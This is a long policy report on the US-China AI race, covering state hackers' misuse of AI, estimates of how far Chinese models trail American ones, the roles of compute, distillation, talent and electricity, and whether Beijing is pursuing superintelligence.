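Most of these cases come from companies that report only the misuse they detect, and they can miss a lot even when their safeguards work. ChatGPT refused to help plan the Chinese campaign against Takaichi, but the operation apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found out because the user later asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report. Attribution is also difficult. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes job fraud that resembled the North Korean schemes, but OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities.

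The companies also see different samples. In Anthropic's September cases, AI usually ran the attack. Microsoft reported a few weeks later that in most of the campaigns it observes, people still choose the targets, make the operational decisions and run the most complex intrusions. Both can be right, because Anthropic picks the most notable cases among Claude's users, while Microsoft watches attacks of every kind, including many that involve no AI. Microsoft's sample is the better guide to what a typical state hacker does today, but Anthropic's cases may show what more of them will do soon. Microsoft expects the remaining limits on automation to fade.

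### Do the four countries form an AI bloc?

The National Interest calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the "Axis of Aggressors". According to ThePrint's *US annual threat assessment focuses on Iran, Pakistan, China and Russia* (2026), US intelligence agencies use the milder phrase "selective cooperation" in their 2026 assessment and say this cooperation increases the threat from each country. It could include AI, but doesn't necessarily.

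The most suggestive evidence of AI passing between them comes from Anthropic, which says that Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies it accuses of distilling Claude, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. Among the queries that reached Claude through Chinese companies, Anthropic found live login credentials tied to a Russian defence agency. Somebody with access to that agency's systems seems to have used a Chinese AI service and unknowingly got an American model. Even if Anthropic's accusations are entirely correct, this was a customer using a product, which requires no agreement between Moscow and Beijing.

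Open weights make such agreements less necessary, since North Korea doesn't need China's permission to download a Chinese model. Chips are different because somebody has to ship them or rent out access. But threat reports track accounts and malware, and wouldn't reveal a chip shipment or a deal between two ministries, so it means little that they don't mention any. The public evidence supports the claim that the four countries have similar targets and use some of the same tools. Calling them an AI bloc would take evidence that Beijing is deliberately supplying the others with models, chips or engineers.

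### What works against a borrower

The argument for racing to the AI frontier is weaker against countries that aren't trying to get there first. The AI capabilities of Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on what others publish, sell or fail to guard, so the more direct response is to secure model weights, screen customers and think carefully before releasing dangerous capabilities.

Faster American progress in AI could even help Russia, Iran and North Korea. Suppose they borrow their AI and always run seven months behind. If American progress doubled in speed, America's lead would represent twice as much progress, but the borrowers would also have better tools on any given date than they would have had otherwise. The size of the gap might matter most in a war between two armies. But the danger to a hospital with unpatched software depends on how good the attacker's tools are, and a better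 American model doesn't protect the hospital unless someone uses it to fix that software.

These tools are already powerful. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over an entire simulated company network through a 32-step attack, although nobody was defending it. If the seven-month lag holds, North Korea will soon have access to similar tools.

Some of the controls seem to be working. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on its less capable models, and none on Mythos or its similarly guarded Fable models. This may be because the safeguards are good, because hackers didn't need a better model, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. But American companies can't put safeguards on a model that a Chinese company publishes, so limiting the spread of capability depends partly on Beijing. The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from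 criminals and terrorists.

Supporters of faster development reply that better models also strengthen defence. Microsoft (2026) argues that AI can also help defenders find flaws and respond to attacks faster. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a flaw that hackers were about to use, and Google stopped them. Google is also testing an agent that repairs flaws automatically. Both companies sell security products, but the argument is sound. Holding back a model can also keep it from people who would have used it to fix flaws.

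Microsoft expects attackers to benefit first in the near term, and it forecasts that known flaws will accumulate for several years because organisations find them faster than they can repair them. Hackers now typically turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack in well under 24 hours. Defenders benefit from better models only once they have access to them and have installed the repairs. This is a reason to give defenders early access to strong models and help with using them, which the United States could do whether it develops AI quickly or slowly.

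## How far is Chinese AI behind American AI?

In 2026, published estimates of the American lead ranged from zero to about nine months, though most of those with a clear method fell between four and eight. The estimates differ because evaluators choose different tests and models and count from different starting dates. They rarely disagree about how well a model did on a given test.

### From test scores to months

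To measure America's lead, an evaluator gives many models the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with checkable answers, and combines each model's results into one score. The lead is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model. This forecast is much less certain, but closer to what people mean when they ask how long America has before China catches up.

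Averaging the percentages would be a poor way to combine tests, because 90% on an easy one may take less ability than 40% on a hard one. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), and Epoch AI instead use item response theory, a method from psychological testing that works out the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is

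p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch's index also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

In April 2026, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800. Every 200 points on its scale triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. The gap looks smaller when measured in months, because DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was only eight months old.

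How many months a point represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so a point represents a little under a month of progress. But Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, and by four months. At 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months. The frontier may have been moving unusually fast that spring, or the irregular timing of releases may have distorted the average. Careful analysts could therefore report a lag of either four or seven months from the same scores.

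### Which models, and from which date?

Epoch AI's seven-month average, the most widely used figure, covers the period since 2023, when the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Its data end in December 2025, just before the four-month figure for open models begins, so some of the difference between the two figures may be real progress by Chinese companies. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute also saw the gap narrow, putting leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

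But an earlier analysis by Epoch AI had open models only three months behind, which doesn't fit a steadily narrowing gap. Open models and Chinese models also overlap only partly. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps Qwen3-Max on its own servers, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

Epoch measures the gap from the dates when models become public. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months, for a total of about nine. Anthropic's staff, for example, had some version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

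The right date to count from depends on the danger. Hackers can't use a private model unless they steal it, so the public release date is the right one for hacking. But a company can use a new model for AI research as soon as training ends, so the end of training is the right date for recursive self-improvement.

### Two Chinese models, many answers

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's own published scores put the model level with American models about two months old. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UK institute's range of four to seven months covers the same model, and CAISI's own estimate was eight months.

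On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored at least 96% and came within three points of GPT-5.5, but those tests have become too easy to distinguish good models from one another. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On CAISI's hacking exercises, V4 scored 32% (an estimate from a partial run) and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

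Private tests are more trustworthy because developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI is part of the American government, so it has an interest in American companies looking good. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science exam to make sure it was running the model properly.

Chinese companies aren't unusual in reporting higher scores for their models than independent testers find. A student project, SPAR (2026), compared 194 pairs of scores and found that developers' own results were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. It also found that the measured gap between Chinese and American models varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

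Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Arena, where people compare two models' work and vote for the better one, Kimi had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of a website. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them, and scaling01 points out that none tested hacking, biology or long documents.

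The same blogger then measured Kimi's lag on two indices. Kimi was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding jobs. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's broader index, based on a preliminary score the blogger calculated. If Chinese models continued on their trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14 months.

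Much of the evidence that the gap has closed comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. War on the Rocks cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the gap between the two countries' best models on Arena fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores behind the second figure as 1,503 and 1,464. These percentages mean very little, because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, on a scale that could start anywhere. On the usual formula, a 39-point difference means the American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two, which is close. But voters can only judge what they see, and someone who can tell which web page looks better may have no idea which model would find more flaws in a bank's software.

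Alvin Graylin gives another low estimate in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, where he says the gap has narrowed to two or three months. He does not explain how he reached that figure. Graylin is a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

Each of these estimates supports someone's policy argument. A short American lead supports Sacks's case for hurrying and Graylin's case that chip controls don't work, while ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months supports its view that America has time to slow down.

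Since the summer the gap seems to have widened again. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Some of the widening is due to new tests in the index that Chinese models do badly on. But in July scaling01 had calculated that on current trends Chinese models would pass American ones on this index in late 2027, and that projection now seems to have been based on a few good months for Chinese models.

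| Lead in months | Source | What it compares | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, by release date | 2023 to 2025 |
| 4 on average | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models from any country | From January 2026 |
| 4 to 7 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 2026 |
| About 8 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests in five fields | April 2026 |
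| 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, on a preliminary Epoch score | July 2026 |
| 2 to 3 | Graylin | Frontier models, no method given | Spring 2026 |
| 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 |
| About 9 | ChinaTalk | Epoch's seven months plus two for unreleased models | Late 2026 |

### How much of the gap does compute explain?

A seven-month lead seems short given how many more chips American companies have than Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to work out why the lead isn't longer, and ChinaTalk describes its calculation.

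IFP estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it concludes that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that. IFP estimates that copying through distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, based on the little evidence available, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

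These numbers fit together if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

If each doubling of chips is worth 3.25 months, then sixteen times as many chips, or four doublings, would be worth 13 months. The 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation would be worth two doublings, or four times as many chips, the same figure 80,000 Hours gives.

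The distillation estimate is the weakest part. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in one experiment DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't show that distillation can advance a frontier-sized model by half a year. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reaches a similar conclusion to IFP's, and thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

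Chinese labs' own innovations could also help explain why China does better than expected given its chips. The policy analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only so much, and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations that American researchers recognise. After Kimi K3 came out, Arena's chief executive told The Information that the model challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

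Followers can also learn a lot without copying any outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. ChinaTalk adds that Chinese labs can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. It therefore suspects that following America saves China more than 6.5 months. It doubts that Chinese labs are just more efficient, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. IFP's 6.5 months is probably best read as a rough estimate of all the benefits of being second, including distillation.

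The compute ratio is also disputed. Avi Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (October 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Parrack's ratio compares the two countries, while IFP's 16 compares their AI labs. But 80,000 Hours also uses 16 for the countries, which partly conflicts with Parrack's estimate. When Parrack compares one leading American lab with a Chinese counterpart, the advantage is only about 3.5 to one.

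IFP's conclusion depends heavily on the choice of ratio. Under the formula above, a nine-fold advantage gives a lead of about ten months, and a 3.5-fold advantage gives about six. Evaluators observe a lead of roughly six months, so the smaller ratio would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. This arithmetic is rough, since a different way of counting chips might need a different conversion into months. But a lab trains its models on its own chips, not its country's, which is a good reason to use the smaller ratio. The case for the larger ratios is that ideas spread quickly between labs in the same country, so each American lab benefits from the experiments of all the others.

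Compute also matters after training, because it limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. Parrack, who favours slowing down on safety grounds, estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because researchers can't split all their work into parallel experiments. But a nine-fold advantage in compute for running AI gives America about nine times as many AI workers.

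Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, made a similar point in 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. He compared chips to production lines, saying that a company with few of them can still build one flagship product but can't make many. He also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but on Epoch's index they didn't.

### Talent, electricity and data

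If China is short of chips, it might compensate with other strengths. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, examined how much each of the commonly suggested ones would help China catch up at the frontier while America slowed down. Qian's answer for talent and electricity was "not much", and the arguments about data suggest the same.

China trains a very large share of the world's AI researchers, but many of them work in the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in America. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have less compute for trying out new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

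The figures for new arrivals look worse for America. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. This is consistent with Qian's figures, which cover people who had already moved, but it weakens Qian's claim that talent flows one way, from China to America. The researchers who stay in China this year won't close a seven-month gap, but they could matter a great deal by 2035.

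China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity while America added 54. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that China has less per person, and that electricity is no use for AI without chips. The point about electricity per person is weak, because a country can direct power to data centres without sharing it equally among its people. The point about chips is much stronger, because China still needs chips even if cheap electricity lets it run less efficient ones.

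That could change if China learns to make enough chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's domestic demand for compute by 2028. Epoch AI is more cautious. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because, although Chinese chips are closing the gap on paper, their software is unstable and poorly documented. America might also run short of power. In Fortune (2026), Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the bank Jefferies, calls China "the big winner in this tech war", partly because of its advantage in power generation. His bank had reduced its exposure to American technology, so it had a financial stake in this view. Qian's conclusion about electricity holds for a slowdown lasting months but may not hold for a ten-year contest.

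Surveillance data, which people often cite as a Chinese advantage, may well improve face recognition systems, but millions of hours of street-camera footage won't teach a model to write software. Developers use raw data mainly in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and Chinese and American labs draw on much the same internet for that text. Chinese-language material makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their content. Developers have also moved their effort to post-training, in which a model practises particular skills. Qian cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised examples and practice tasks, and China's industry for making those is young.

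### Factories and users

China leads in manufacturing. Graylin notes that it accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. He also notes that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and argues that America is chasing superintelligence while China puts "good enough" AI to work. JPMorganChase describes America as betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that wide adoption and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more.

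Robots and users don't do much to improve a frontier model directly. They can bring in money to pay for the next one, but so far the money is mostly American. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. But a country that uses AI well in its factories could grow faster, export more and produce more drones in a long war, even if its best model were a year behind. Running AI for hundreds of millions of people also takes chips, so China's shortage of compute limits how widely it can adopt AI.

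### Systems that nobody outside can test

Independent evaluators mostly test models that companies have released or shown to them. They can't rule out a secret Chinese model that is better than anything Moonshot or DeepSeek has published, although such a model would need a lot of chips, which Chinese companies are already short of. They also can't rule out that American laboratories have secret models better than the ones they have published.

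Military systems are even harder to compare. Public benchmarks don't test models on jammed signals or classified reports, and armies don't publish their scores. The age of the model soldiers have may matter more than the age of the best one in a laboratory. Graylin says that approving a model for the American military's classified work can take more than 12 months, longer than almost any estimate of the American lead. He also says Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, but he offers little evidence.

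He cites reports that American planners in the 2026 Iran operations used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the reports are right, the planners used a weaker model than one the Chinese company Moonshot had already released for free. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on Epoch's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights anyone could download from November 2025, scores 145.

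## Is the Chinese government racing to build superintelligence?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to build superintelligence yet. Its published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and there is no public sign of a national project to build AI smarter than people. But several of China's leading AI companies say they want to build it, and the state is helping the industry with electricity, computing power and customers.

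Much of this debate concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon, so people often treat a race to AGI as a race to superintelligence.

### What the plans say

The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 was the document that first alarmed Washington. It set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), the plan also encouraged the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, public administration and the military. Ngor Luong is an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress.

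The goal commits China to a high rank in AI by a certain date. China could reach that rank with excellent factory robots and medical software, without superintelligence. American intelligence agencies describe the goal more strongly, as displacing the United States, but that still means leading an industry. The plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders now think about AGI.

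In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" initiative, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the aim is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and links China's interest in robots to its ageing population.

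The same emphasis appears in schools. Beijing wants every schoolchild to be AI-literate by 2030, and nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education, according to The Business Times' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of teaching in AI skills a year. Most of these children will learn to use AI, but few will ever build a frontier model.

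The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is more ambiguous. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and gives computing power its own chapter. It also says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, this cautious wording leaves China uncommitted to any particular approach. Luong adds that the Chinese term for "general AI" refers to broadly capable systems and doesn't imply human-level intelligence. The phrase could therefore mean AGI or software that works in many industries. Either way, the plan goes further than AI Plus did seven months earlier.

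China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from electricity by using it widely and loses little by getting it second. The agency would probably have chosen a different comparison if it expected AI to give a decisive strategic advantage to the first country to build it.

Beijing's reaction to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" doesn't settle the matter either, because it was a diplomatic courtesy about a word. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed on "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" the switch and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

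### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, has done the most to challenge the idea that the US and China are racing to build it. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent or that today's methods will be enough to reach it. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a big investment like the Manhattan Project. In their view, the race to AGI is among American companies.

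Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They agree that China doesn't seem to be racing, and they think that neither secrecy nor technology controls have yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race.

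Some Chinese experts describe their country in similar terms. At a meeting in Tokyo, Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists heard one say that big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI but that the idea doesn't drive Communist Party policy (*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, 2025). Kulacki doesn't name the expert, and a Chinese academic speaking to Americans has reasons to be reassuring. But scepticism about AI also appears in publications for Chinese readers. Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that enormous spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology sector, especially in America, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

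The spending figures are better evidence than these opinions. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion, under a third of the American one. The gap in computation between the biggest training runs was even larger. Grok 4, made by the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

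Beijing has also passed up chances to develop AI faster. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them. A government desperate to build the best model would have wanted every chip it could get. Beijing may have accepted a delay to help its own chip industry, which would make sense if it expected a long contest.

The main problem with this evidence is that it would look much the same if China wanted to race but couldn't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the reason, their strategy could change when they get more of both. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China chose its approach or was forced into it.

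### The case that it is, or soon could be

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The three Chinese companies make some of the best models in the world, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their aims as marketing.

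Still, a company's ambition to build AGI doesn't make it a national project. Alibaba can pursue AGI to please investors, attract researchers or sell cloud services, just as American companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's investigation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If the Chinese government considered Zhipu's goal a matter of national survival, it could presumably have given the company more money.

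The state does support the AI industry. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, often for data centres that use Chinese chips. The government also subsidises customers' access to AI models. This support is as useful for getting AI into factories as it would be in a race to AGI. Luong notes that China's central and local governments use similar industrial policies in other sectors.

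Chinese companies are also becoming less dependent on American hardware. According to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, Alibaba is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. This shift would leave Beijing better equipped to pursue superintelligence if it decided to. But American restrictions are pushing the companies in this direction, so the shift doesn't prove that Beijing has such a plan.

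China might also be pursuing AGI by a route other than large language models. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that giving language models more compute will be enough, and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Outsiders who look only for giant language models could miss an effort like his.

Secrecy about military work leaves a bigger gap in the evidence. Public sources can't rule out a classified project to build superintelligence, though China's chip shortage would limit such a project too.

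The strongest argument for worrying is that China could start racing later. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously and then become a formidable competitor. The evidence that China wasn't racing in 2025 doesn't refute him, because governments can change course quickly and Chinese leaders can see what American AI does as well as anyone. Rendall and colleagues share part of this worry, but they think that describing AI development as a race could itself push China into racing.

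### How the race framing reached Washington

Transformer's investigation dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. After China's State Council published its AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in The Atlantic. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

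The idea became policy under President Biden. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. After that, senior officials increasingly worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate everyone else. In 2024 the commission that now employs Luong recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

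The Trump administration still spoke of a race with China but defined winning differently. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of China's. Biden's officials had cited the race as a reason to deny China chips, while Sacks cited it as a reason to sell them, so the term needs a clearer definition.

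Many of the people promoting the race framing wanted something from the government or from investors. The examples below come from Transformer.

| Who | What they argued | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | America must lead in military AI or China will | Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | No mandatory safety tests for powerful models |
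| Meta, through a group it funds | America must protect its competitive edge over China | Fewer state laws on AI |
| OpenAI | Democratic AI must prevail over Chinese Communist AI | Faster data-centre construction, more government customers and looser copyright rules |
| Aschenbrenner | The survival of the free world is at stake | A hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres |
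| Anthropic | China could surpass America if it builds powerful AI first | Export controls, which would also hold back Chinese competitors |

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, calls the race framing "a critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. The timing of the contracts fits that view, but the Pentagon might have bought the same software without any warnings about China.

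Transformer's investigation isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because it draws on a paper that the investigation's author co-wrote with him. Both also offer stronger evidence about who says China is racing than about whether it is. Even if a company profits from warning about a race, the warning may be true.

Many people who believe in the race have no commercial stake in it. Transformer names Jason Matheny as one of the people behind the export controls. He had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before working on technology policy in Washington. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, also supported some of this thinking by funding CSET and RAND, which influenced Biden's officials. It has close links with Anthropic, so it isn't entirely independent of the AI industry. But it is also Transformer's main funder, so it has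 paid both for work that promoted the race framing and for work that attacks it.

The sincere case follows from what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine". On this view, recursive self-improvement will turn even a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. An official who believes this would be alarmed by even a modest chance that China is racing, because by the time there was proof it could be too late to respond. The argument is logical, but it assumes that takeoff will be fast and that the winner will be able to control what it builds. The second assumption is at least as doubtful as any claim about China.

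### China's own rules

China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law. The State Council has been working on one since 2023 and said in May 2026 that it was speeding up. A 2024 Communist Party resolution called for an "AI security oversight system". In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

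Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see these as meaningful steps towards safety, but much of the official concern is about politics. In September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned that other countries could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political and ideological security. VandeHei concludes that the government worries most about AI turning against it. A state can regulate chatbots strictly for that reason and still want superintelligence, so the rules are only weak evidence that China isn't racing. They do show that Beijing will burden its AI companies when it thinks its own security is at risk.

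American rhetoric can make it harder for Chinese advocates of AI safety to make their case. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### How Beijing reads a slowdown

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Washington to stop selling China powerful chips. Beijing responded to both requests together. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the commerce ministry called the plan a Cold War script. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported a rebuttal from the foreign ministry.

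Chinese state media then described the whole American debate as an argument about how to contain China. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies want everyone else to slow down because they find it harder to stay ahead. Ma predicted that no company would really slow down itself. That prediction was wrong if Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since said that they did slow their internal development, are telling the truth. Altman said that slowing down was a real competitive disadvantage.

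But the suspicion of containment has a basis in Amodei's own words. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans would always want a bigger lead.

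At a forum in Hong Kong in December, senior Chinese AI experts rejected the calls for a slowdown, The Free Press Journal reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

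These experts advise the government but don't speak for it. Gao's position was less absolute than his slogan, since he said restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the two proposals might cover some of the same systems. Gong also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

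Xi prefers to talk about cooperation. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said in July 2026, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Cooperation also serves China's interests, since China gains influence when developing countries adopt its open models. Trump told the APEC summit in November that America would oppose any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Refusing limits doesn't prove that either government is racing to build superintelligence, because a country that was behind and only wanted to catch up would refuse them too.

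### Telling a racer from a follower

The abilities of Chinese models are better evidence of whether China is racing than speeches and company slogans, which would sound much the same either way. A follower gains new abilities after the leader has shown that they are possible. If Chinese models repeatedly reached important abilities first, or kept improving at the same speed while American models slowed down, China would no longer be just following. But ambitious companies could achieve this without a national project.

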